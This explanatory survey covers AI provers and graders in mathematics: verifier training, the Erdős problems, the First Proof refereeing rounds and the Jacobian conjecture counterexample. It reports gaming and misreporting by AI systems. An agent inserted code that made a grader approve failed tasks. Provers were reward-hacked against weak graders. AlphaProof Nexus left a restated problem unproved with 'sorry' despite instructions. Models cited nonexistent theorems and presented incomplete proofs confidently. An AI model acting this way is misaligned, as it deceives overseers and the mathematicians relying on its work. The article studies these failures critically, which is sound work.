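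### Training graders and provers

Most of these graders were general-purpose models. Researchers have also trained models specifically to grade, such as ProofVerifier. These are called generative verifiers because they write an analysis before giving a verdict.

Yang and colleagues collected contest problems and had several models write proofs for them, some from scratch and others by rephrasing a correct proof or filling in steps that the researchers had removed from one. Three models then judged every proof, five times in all, and the team kept only proofs that received the same verdict each time. People checked samples from each of the 30 combinations of problem source, writing method and model, and rejected 12 combinations. In those they accepted, the models' verdicts agreed with human judgements 94.3% of the time on average. This left about 20,900 labelled proofs and took less than 100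 hours of human work.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model read a proof, wrote an analysis and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", earning a reward if the verdict matched the label. The largest version's accuracy on a test of 238 proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. A grader that marked every proof correct would have scored 59%.

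Rewarding graders only for the right verdict meant that even a random guess earned a reward half the time. Early in training, the graders tended to accept proofs too easily, with a short comment, and a common training method reinforced these short acceptances more strongly than long explanations of an error. Training also rewarded analyses that had become repetitive or incoherent but ended in the right verdict. If this continued, the model often broke down within five to ten more steps. The team changed how much weight training gave to short and long answers, and added another model that withheld the reward from incoherent analyses.

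A grader can give better verdicts without understanding the mathematics better. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a grader in a similar way, and its precision on contest proofs rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on difficult problems with known numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and there its precision rose only from 60% to 63%. By the formula above, the trained grader passed 17% of the solutions with right answers and about 10% of those with wrong ones. It had become much stricter but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that it had mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications.

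A model can also learn to grade its own proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that combines the two skills in four steps:

1. Train a verifier to find faults in proofs.
2. Add a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real. Otherwise the verifier could reach the right verdict by inventing errors.
3. Train the prover to look for faults in its own proof and to fix them before submitting it.
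4. As the proofs become harder to judge, run many automatic checks on each one, and use the results as new labels to improve the verifier without human marking.

The process then repeats. A better verifier trains a better prover, and the prover's harder proofs improve the verifier. The finished model performed strongly on competition problems, so this kind of training clearly can improve real mathematical ability. Its weak point is the fourth step. If every automatic check misses the same kind of error, proofs with that error will be labeled correct, and the next verifier will learn to miss it too.

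A model may also score its own proofs too high. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but scored o3's proofs almost exactly right. DeepSeek-R1 scored both its own proofs and Gemini's about a point too high. However, o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low.

### Can a prover learn to persuade its grader?

When researchers train a proof-writing model against a grader, the model gets a reward for any proof the grader accepts. It can increase its reward by writing better proofs or by writing bad ones that the grader fails to catch. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which a model learned to mislead from the feedback of an evaluator who could not fully check its claims.

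There is good evidence of this outside mathematics. In *Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday computer tasks, an agent trained against a model grader learned to insert increasingly complicated code into its output. The code led the grader to approve failed tasks. This stopped working after the researchers added a simple style check.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect on medical and science questions. The researchers trained a model with either a weaker or a stronger grader and used a separate panel of graders as the reference. Before training, the weaker grader agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. The model's performance peaked at training step 200 with the weaker grader but was still improving at the end of training with the stronger one. Even the stronger grader, however, kept giving credit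 for some new supposed improvements that the panel rejected.

The evidence for mathematical proofs is less direct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, discussed earlier, found that repeated revision could get deeply flawed proofs past a grader, even without training. ProofGrader kept choosing better proofs as the number of attempts rose to 16, while some methods that compared proofs in pairs showed signs of decline. But choosing among 16 proofs is a much weaker test of a grader than a long training run, in which a prover can find a weakness and exploit it thousands of times.

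None of these experiments had experts mark a prover's work at several stages of training to see whether the AI grader's marks rose faster than the experts' marks. That would be the most useful test. Until someone does it, a rising score from the grader used to train a prover is weak evidence that the prover's proofs are improving, and marks from experts or an unrelated grader should count for much more. Even an unrelated grader may need regular retesting. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) warns that model graders could become less reliable as new models write proofs in new styles.

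### Certifying proofs and finding errors

A grader's approval can easily be mistaken for stronger evidence than it is. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) used two copies of GPT-5, one to write proofs and one to check them. If the checker rejected a proof, it located the fault and gave its reasons, and the prover tried again. Once the checker accepted a proof, the system was supposed to translate it into Lean. A person would confirm that the Lean statement matched the original, and Lean would check the proof. According to the abstract, the method solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory.

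A notice at the top of the paper says that none of these "proofs" should be taken as correct yet. Translating them into Lean was taking longer than expected, and the team had begun asking human experts to check the results. The claims then depended largely on one copy of GPT-5 approving another's work, and Le Duc and Liberti were right not to treat that approval as proof.

The same kind of model can be much more useful for finding errors. Ospanov and colleagues' study included a geometry proof worth 2 points that contained a planted error. When Kimi K2.5 graded it without a marking scheme, it flagged the claim that two lines were perpendicular, on the grounds that both were perpendicular to a third line and therefore parallel. A person can check this in a minute with a diagram, without trusting Kimi. With the marking scheme, Kimi gave the same proof full marks in every run, which left a reader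 nothing specific to check.

An AI grader that reports an error that isn't there wastes the time of whoever checks the sound step, but if it certifies a wrong proof, the error can spread into other work. False alarms can still be a nuisance in large numbers. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from new research papers, the AI grader tended to reject proofs for small imprecisions that mathematicians would have ignored. A grader this strict suits an author fixing a draft before sending it to a referee, since the author can quickly dismiss trivial complaints.

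If a grader finds no errors in a proof, that is some evidence that the proof is correct, especially if the grader has caught errors in similar proofs before. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the grader accepts incorrect proofs of that kind, which can only be measured on proofs that experts have already marked. Such proofs are plentiful for olympiad problems but scarce for research.

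## The Erdős problems: from attempts to new results

The main testing ground for AI on unsolved mathematics has been a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. Most of the problems concern whole numbers, networks or arrangements of points, and they vary widely in difficulty and importance.

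Erdős scattered these questions across papers and letters, so in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, Erdős Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had worded unclearly. The site marks each problem as "open" or "solved", but The Decoder reports that "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

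### The October 2025 announcement

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

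The search had begun with Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician who was using ChatGPT to search the literature. Scientific American reports that Sawhney entered one of the problems and ChatGPT pointed to a paper that answered it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more. In his post, Sellke had correctly described the problems as "listed as open", which Weil changed to "previously unsolved".

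Olson wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, since according to Sawhney, ChatGPT gave the reference. The false claim came from the people who announced the result. Sawhney and Sellke later listed the ten problems under "previously published solutions" in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

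The search was still useful, because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that someone had already solved. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since that October, mostly by finding old papers. But an AI tool's ability to find published proofs is little evidence that the new proofs it writes can be trusted.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

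From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a system called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes, so readers can calculate the system's precision. Most announcements don't include enough information to do this.

Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language. One part generates a solution, a second, the verifier, looks for faults, and a third revises the solution. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Mathematicians then graded the approved answers. Most were not specialists in the relevant area, so they first narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which a smaller group of experts examined closely.

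| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | – | – |
| Answers passed by the AI verifier | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 94.3% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| New results | 4 | 30.8% | 2.0% |

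The graders left out 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 31.5% gave a valid argument, 6.5% answered the question Erdős had asked, and 2% gave a new result.

Aletheia did much better on easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, counting only the problems it answered, Aletheia was 96% accurate on olympiad-level problems and more than 82% accurate on PhD-level exercises. Those tests used slightly different versions of the underlying model, but the fall to 31.5% is far too large for that to be a likely explanation.

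However, the system often reported failure. Excluding the 12 ambiguous answers, 625 problems ended without a technically correct solution that the verifier passed. The system gave up on 488 of these and passed a wrong answer on the other 137, or 22%. The 22% is a failure rate for the whole process rather than a single check, because a wrong solution could be revised several times before the verifier accepted it.

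Solutions with small mistakes could also count as "technically correct". Aletheia's solution to problem 652 cited a theorem that the graders could not find and used the wrong exponents from a similar one. The argument worked once the graders put in the right exponents, so they counted it as correct. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the original answer to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because a key step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run. Kevin Barreto, a team member, later formalised the solution in Lean.

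The number of results counted as new fell because people found earlier work, not because they found errors in the proofs. The team had once counted nine. After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the solution to problem 935 used a construction that van Doorn had posted in November in a comment on another problem. This reduced the count from five to four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, still gives five.

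### How a correct proof can mislead

A valid proof may repeat a known result. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted an AI proof for problem 333. He and a friend, Liam Price, believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that a 1977 paper Erdős co-wrote already contained the answer. The Google DeepMind team knew about the paper because Aletheia had found it a few weeks earlier.

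A model may also reproduce a known proof without citing it. A remark in a 1981 paper solves problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realise that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's reasoning never mentioned that paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel. Feng and colleagues suspect "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model repeating something from its training data as if it were new. From their records, they can tell which pages the system opened during the run, but not everything it learned in training.

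Loosely worded questions were a bigger problem. Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct solutions answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, and that version was often trivial. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left out a condition, but more often a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one. The team had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, and doing so would probably have prevented some of these failures.

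Problem 124 shows how this can happen even with a formal proof. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of it in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether this was a big deal, Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the formal statement was right. Erdős gave the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known theorem. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it was for this version and not the one Erdős had meant to pose.

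A result can also be new but so easy that it has little mathematical value. Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, with no four on a circle. It asks whether at least one of them must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no with the following arrangement:

- Put 2m points on the vertical axis, at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ for m consecutive values of k, starting at 10.
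- Put another 2m points on the horizontal axis, at 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ for the same values of k. This makes n = 4m points in total.

A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ on the horizontal axis, so its distances to the 2m points there take only m different values. The other points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1 more, so the total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis. A circle through four of the points would have to cross each axis twice. By a standard theorem of geometry, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible here.

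Anyone who remembers some school geometry can check this proof. In other papers, Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the arrangement. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong, so the team counted problem 654 as only partly solved.

Lean would not detect any of these faults. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took longer than checking the mathematics.

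### The four new results

Of the four problems, Aletheia fully solved only 652 and 1051, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* rates the novelty of the results as negligible for 652, 654 and 1040, and minor for 1051.

Problem 1051 asks whether the infinite sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the aₙ are increasing whole numbers that grow at least about as fast as c raised to the power 2ⁿ, for some c greater than 1. Aletheia proved that it must. Suppose instead that the sum equals a fraction p/q. If we multiply the part of the sum that remains after the first n − 1 terms by q and by the product a₁a₂…aₙ, all the denominators cancel and the result is a positive whole number.

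The proof then shows that, if the sum is a fraction, the product must grow roughly like L raised to the power 2 × 2ⁿ, for some L greater than 1. The remaining part of the sum shrinks roughly like 1 over L raised to the power 3 × 2ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives a number that approaches zero, which no positive whole number can do. This sketch leaves out a few small corrections that the full proof handles. A group of mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and another Google system to generalise the result in a research paper.

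### Problems 728 and 729

By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain expressions built from factorials divide one another. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto used Aristotle to produce a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language and matches each lemma to its part of the Lean code, so a reader can follow the argument and rely on Lean to check the details.

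The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. In the same post, he said the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's users had reconstructed it, and noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problem 729. Barreto stresses that both arguments closely follow earlier human work, and they appear to draw on papers by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) described 728 as an open but minor problem.

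Barreto and Price got these results partly by presenting problems to GPT-5.2 as easier than they were, because it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. This trick could also make a model more likely to "prove" something false, but Lean checked the proof of Problem 728.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's next large attempt used Lean from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models write Lean proofs and use Lean's error messages to correct them. Several copies of the model work in parallel and build on one another's partial proofs. They can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, an older Google system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean.

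The researchers ran it on 353 Erdős problems already stated in Lean. It solved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Experts on the team confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problem, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants.

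Some of these results are harder than the ones from December. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years. Another, problem 125, dates from 1996 and concerns two sets of whole numbers: those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those written with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a fixed share of all whole numbers.

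"Density" has several definitions, however. Natural density is the limit of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set, and this limit may not exist. Lower density always exists, because it uses the lowest level that the share keeps returning to. After AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for natural density, the team changed the statement to lower density, and the system proved that the lower density is zero. A similar correction to one part of problem 741 replaced "density" with "upper density", and the system solved that version as well.

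The failed attempts show why checking the entire proof matters. The system often moved the main difficulty into a single lemma that was just the original problem slightly reworded, then left that lemma unproved using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Telling it not to do this didn't stop it. In other attempts it left lemmas unproved, citing them as known results, but the researchers found that those results didn't exist. A tired referee might miss either fault in a written proof, but Lean reports every `sorry`.

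Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their system on 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model had translated the questions into Lean, which made mistakes in the statements more likely, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the published sequence. It found proofs of 44 conjectures that human reviewers later judged to be correctly stated and previously unproved. This check is a simple way to catch wrong definitions, but a definition can match the first few terms and still give wrong ones later.

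### The list in 2026

On 31 October 2025 Bloom's site listed 1,105 problems, 685 open and 420 solved. By August 2026 Quanta Magazine counted 652 open and 565 solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* also gives 652 unsolved out of 1,217. The increase of 145 solved problems is not a count of new AI proofs, because it includes solutions by people and rediscovered old solutions, and some of the 112 problems added since October may already have had solutions.

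A better measure of progress would count only problems that experts find difficult and interesting. For Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom chose 68 such problems that were still open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. An OpenAI model solved one of the best-known Erdős problems, the unit distance conjecture, in May 2026.

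Many of the proofs people now post have had no expert check. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that users increasingly submit 100-to-200-page papers that AI has written and checked. He said of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

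## First Proof: unpublished research questions and expert referees

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses questions whose answers mathematicians have recently found but not yet published. This gives referees a correct answer to compare with and reduces the risk that a model has copied a published solution. That risk is harder to rule out with Erdős problems, because one marked "open" may already have a published solution, and nobody can list everything a model saw in training.

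### Ten questions with hidden answers

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that most were lemmas, small results needed for a longer paper, and that each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The team posted encrypted answers and unlocked them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one that searched the internet.

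The answers to the First Proof questions had never appeared online or in a talk. However, the team had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models beforehand. It turned off data sharing for training, but the companies still kept the chats for a few days or weeks.

A partial answer to the first question was already public. Martin Hairer, who set the question, had once posted a very short sketch of the proof on his personal homepage, and an archived copy survived, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of OpenAI's models found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. No model in the team's tests filled in the missing steps.

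Related published work helped the models more. In the organisers' own tests, public models correctly answered only the ninth and tenth questions. The ninth was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. On the tenth, the model's solution was better than the human one, but Tamara Kolda, who set the question, later found its main idea in an older paper that the model had not cited. Even when an answer is hidden, a model can adapt the proof of a similar result.

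### First-round results

First Proof did not grade the first round, so the counts below reflect informal agreement among mathematicians. They come from Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026).

| System | Questions apparently answered correctly (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Public models in the organisers' tests | 2 |
| Public models, including outside groups' efforts | 3 |
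| OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6 (experts disagreed about one) |

OpenAI posted answers to all ten questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of them had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to a possible gap in at least one of the six, and by mid-March five of the ten answers were considered correct. If those five were all among Pachocki's six, 83% of the answers he picked were considered correct, compared with 50% of all ten. Many solutions from other participants also looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

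Together, the two companies' systems at least partly solved eight questions, while people using public models solved three in total. The companies may have had better models or better software around them, but nobody outside the companies could rule out human help. OpenAI's systems received "expert feedback" from mathematicians during the week, which the rules did not allow. Google said nobody had intervened in its runs. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who was not involved in First Proof, told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

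### The second round

Harvard FAS reports that in the second round, in spring 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves and turned down offers to test internal models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and gives the outcome for every solution. The project accepts unrestricted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI, but does not use them to pay its editors or directors.

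Mathematicians from outside the team supplied the ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The contributors first tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and none of these models solved any of the final ten. The set therefore over-represents problems that are hard for models, so the scores may understate how well models do on research questions in general.

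The organisers tested four systems:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's public model, with one prompt per problem.
- ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University.
- The Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).
- Momus, from Princeton University.

The last three are harnesses, software that calls existing models many times and has them check and revise drafts. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions in total. A technical fault also corrupted part of Momus's run.

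Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that another expert could fix it without a further check. Bad writing or citations could not lower a correct solution below "minor revisions". The editors then settled on one rating per solution, and a solution passed if it was rated "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

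| System | Solutions | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 39 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed (44%), and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The UCLA harness produced passing solutions to the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better and passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had failed. One was Problem 5, about a randomly driven equation. ProofCouncil's proof was new, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

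Abouzaid and colleagues give no statistic for agreement between referees, but the editors' summaries describe mostly unanimous verdicts. Where referees differed, they chose neighbouring ratings, as when one referee rated a solution to Problem 1 "essentially flawless" and another chose "minor revisions". The summaries mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. The referees met in person and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their judgements were not fully independent. Scientific American gives ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score as four to five because some answers were close to the line between minor and major revisions.

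The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the AI systems would solve it. Problem 6, about a kind of lattice, reportedly took four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Problem 4, in geometry, took its author about two weeks of part-time work, and all four systems failed. The systems did best where the literature already contained a similar argument. Three of them solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of those three didn't cite the proof, although they reused its labels for points.

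### Confidence and correctness

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, has said that models produce a confident solution about 90% of the time. The second round fits that estimate. The editors' summaries describe only five of the 39 solutions as containing a statement that they were incomplete, and all five failed. Of the other 34 (87% of the total), 17 passed and 17 failed.

| System | Solutions with no reported admission of incompleteness | Passed |
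|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 8 | 6 |
| UCLA harness | 9 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Momus | 7 | 1 |

An admission of failure was therefore informative, but rare. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro may have discouraged such admissions, since it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". There were also a few admissions in the first round. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro reported that it couldn't answer the sixth question and proved a weaker result instead, while Gemini claimed a full proof whose ending was too vague to check.

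The third round, in October 2026, deducted points for wrong answers, so a system did better to leave a problem blank than to guess. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, using newer models, had answered nine of ten problems correctly and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered seven on its own, for only $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted.

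The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) marks only one system, Anthropic's Siege, as leaving problems unanswered. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to have submitted three wrong answers despite the penalty. That would make its precision 70%, up from 50% for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The two rounds used different problems, so a better model may explain only part of the rise.

### Where a wrong proof breaks

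Problem 3 of the second round, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, can be stated simply in terms of coins. Several biased coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

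Two examples rule out almost everything above 1/3:

- If p is between 1/2 and 1, use two coins of weight 1/2. The total reaches p only if both land heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p.
- If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, use three coins of weight 1/3. At least two must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, again less than p. For p = 0.4 it is 0.352.

The inequality is easy to prove for p = 1/2 and p = 1, so the hard part is the range up to 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov suspect the inequality holds there, but their proof covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think proving it for the whole range could be about as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

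ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both claimed proofs for the whole range. Each proof used one lemma to compare coins of unequal weight with coins of equal weight, and a second lemma to finish the equal-weight case, where only the number of heads matters. Both systems attributed these lemmas to papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA harness's comparison lemma, so that proof fails at the step meant to overcome the main difficulty. ChatGPT's version of the lemma was so strong that even a slightly weaker form would settle a version of another open conjecture.

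The rest of the ChatGPT argument appeared correct, and its conclusion may well be true. The two systems' agreement added little support, because both used the same underlying model. ProofCouncil, which also used that model, proved the inequality only for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new, and the solution passed with minor revisions.

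Other rejected solutions failed in a similar way. The referees often found that they worked out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't support it. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and anyone who opened Guth's paper could discover that it contains no such theorem.

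ChatGPT's error on Problem 5 was much harder to see. The problem was to determine whether a random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The proof needed a property to hold for every starting point, but ChatGPT cited a result that guarantees it only for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. A second equilibrium could lie entirely within those exceptions. The editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

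### The cost of expert refereeing

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 40 minutes and $12 per problem. The 30 referees then spent two days on the 39 solutions, or about one and a half days of expert time per solution. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers recruited referees for the second round partly because some answers from the first had been nearly impossible to check.

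Experts can sometimes reject a proof without finding its faulty line. One question in the first round concerned an inequality that is true for polynomials with only real roots but false for polynomials in general. ChatGPT's proof never used the assumption that the roots were real, so Nikhil Srivastava, who had set the question, knew its strategy could not work.

Momus's answer to Problem 4 failed an even simpler test. The problem compares two four-dimensional boxes, and its conditions still hold if every edge of both boxes doubles in length. This doubling multiplies one side of Momus's inequalities by 2⁴ = 16 and the other by 2⁵ = 32, so repeated doubling or halving would eventually make each inequality false, whichever side was meant to be larger. The inequalities in the actual theorem pass this test because doubling multiplies both sides by the same factor.

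Partly correct proofs can take longer to assess. In its answer to Problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a claim as known although nobody had published a proof of it. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10.

Mathematicians normally save time by using the quality of the writing as a first clue to the quality of the mathematics. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, who helped lead the UCLA team, says that people who are bad at mathematics also tend to write it badly, but that "AI has broken that signal". He warns that AI answers "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

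The second round partly supports this warning. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 was mostly clear but lacked the most important step. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 was correct, although one referee called it the worst written of the four. But bad writing was sometimes a clue, since several of Momus's rejected answers contained sentences that made no mathematical sense.

A referee who can't rely on style has to read the whole argument. At one and a half days per manuscript, the same 30 people would take more than seven working weeks to check the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, even if every manuscript were as short as a First Proof answer.

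## Results checked by calculation or by expert readers

Readers can check some AI results without a referee. In July 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check. Such a counterexample is a certificate, an object that people can quickly confirm is correct without following how someone found it.

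Two other famous results of 2026 had no certificate. Mathematicians had to read the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A computer checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but physicists still had to decide whether the computer had checked the right theorem.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using a polynomial formula for each output. Here is one with two inputs:

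F(x, y) = (x + (x + y)², y − (x + y)²).

Its Jacobian matrix records how fast each output changes as each input changes. Writing s for x + y, the matrix is

| | Rate of change in x | Rate of change in y |
|---|---|---|
| x + s² | 1 + 2s | 2s |
| y − s² | −2s | 1 − 2s |

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two:

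(1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) − (2s)(−2s) = 1 − 4s² + 4s² = 1.

If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends different points very close to it to different outputs. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, and polynomial formulas recover the inputs from the outputs. If the outputs are u and v, then u + v = x + y, so x = u − (u + v)² and y = v + (u + v)². The map (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero when x = 0, and it sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same output, (1, 0).

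The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps over the complex numbers in any number of variables. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, polynomial formulas can recover the inputs from the outputs. The one-variable case is easy. For two or more variables, mathematicians produced many supposed proofs over the decades, and others found subtle errors in them.

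Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on X on 20 July. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map has three inputs, x, y and z, and these three outputs:

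- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

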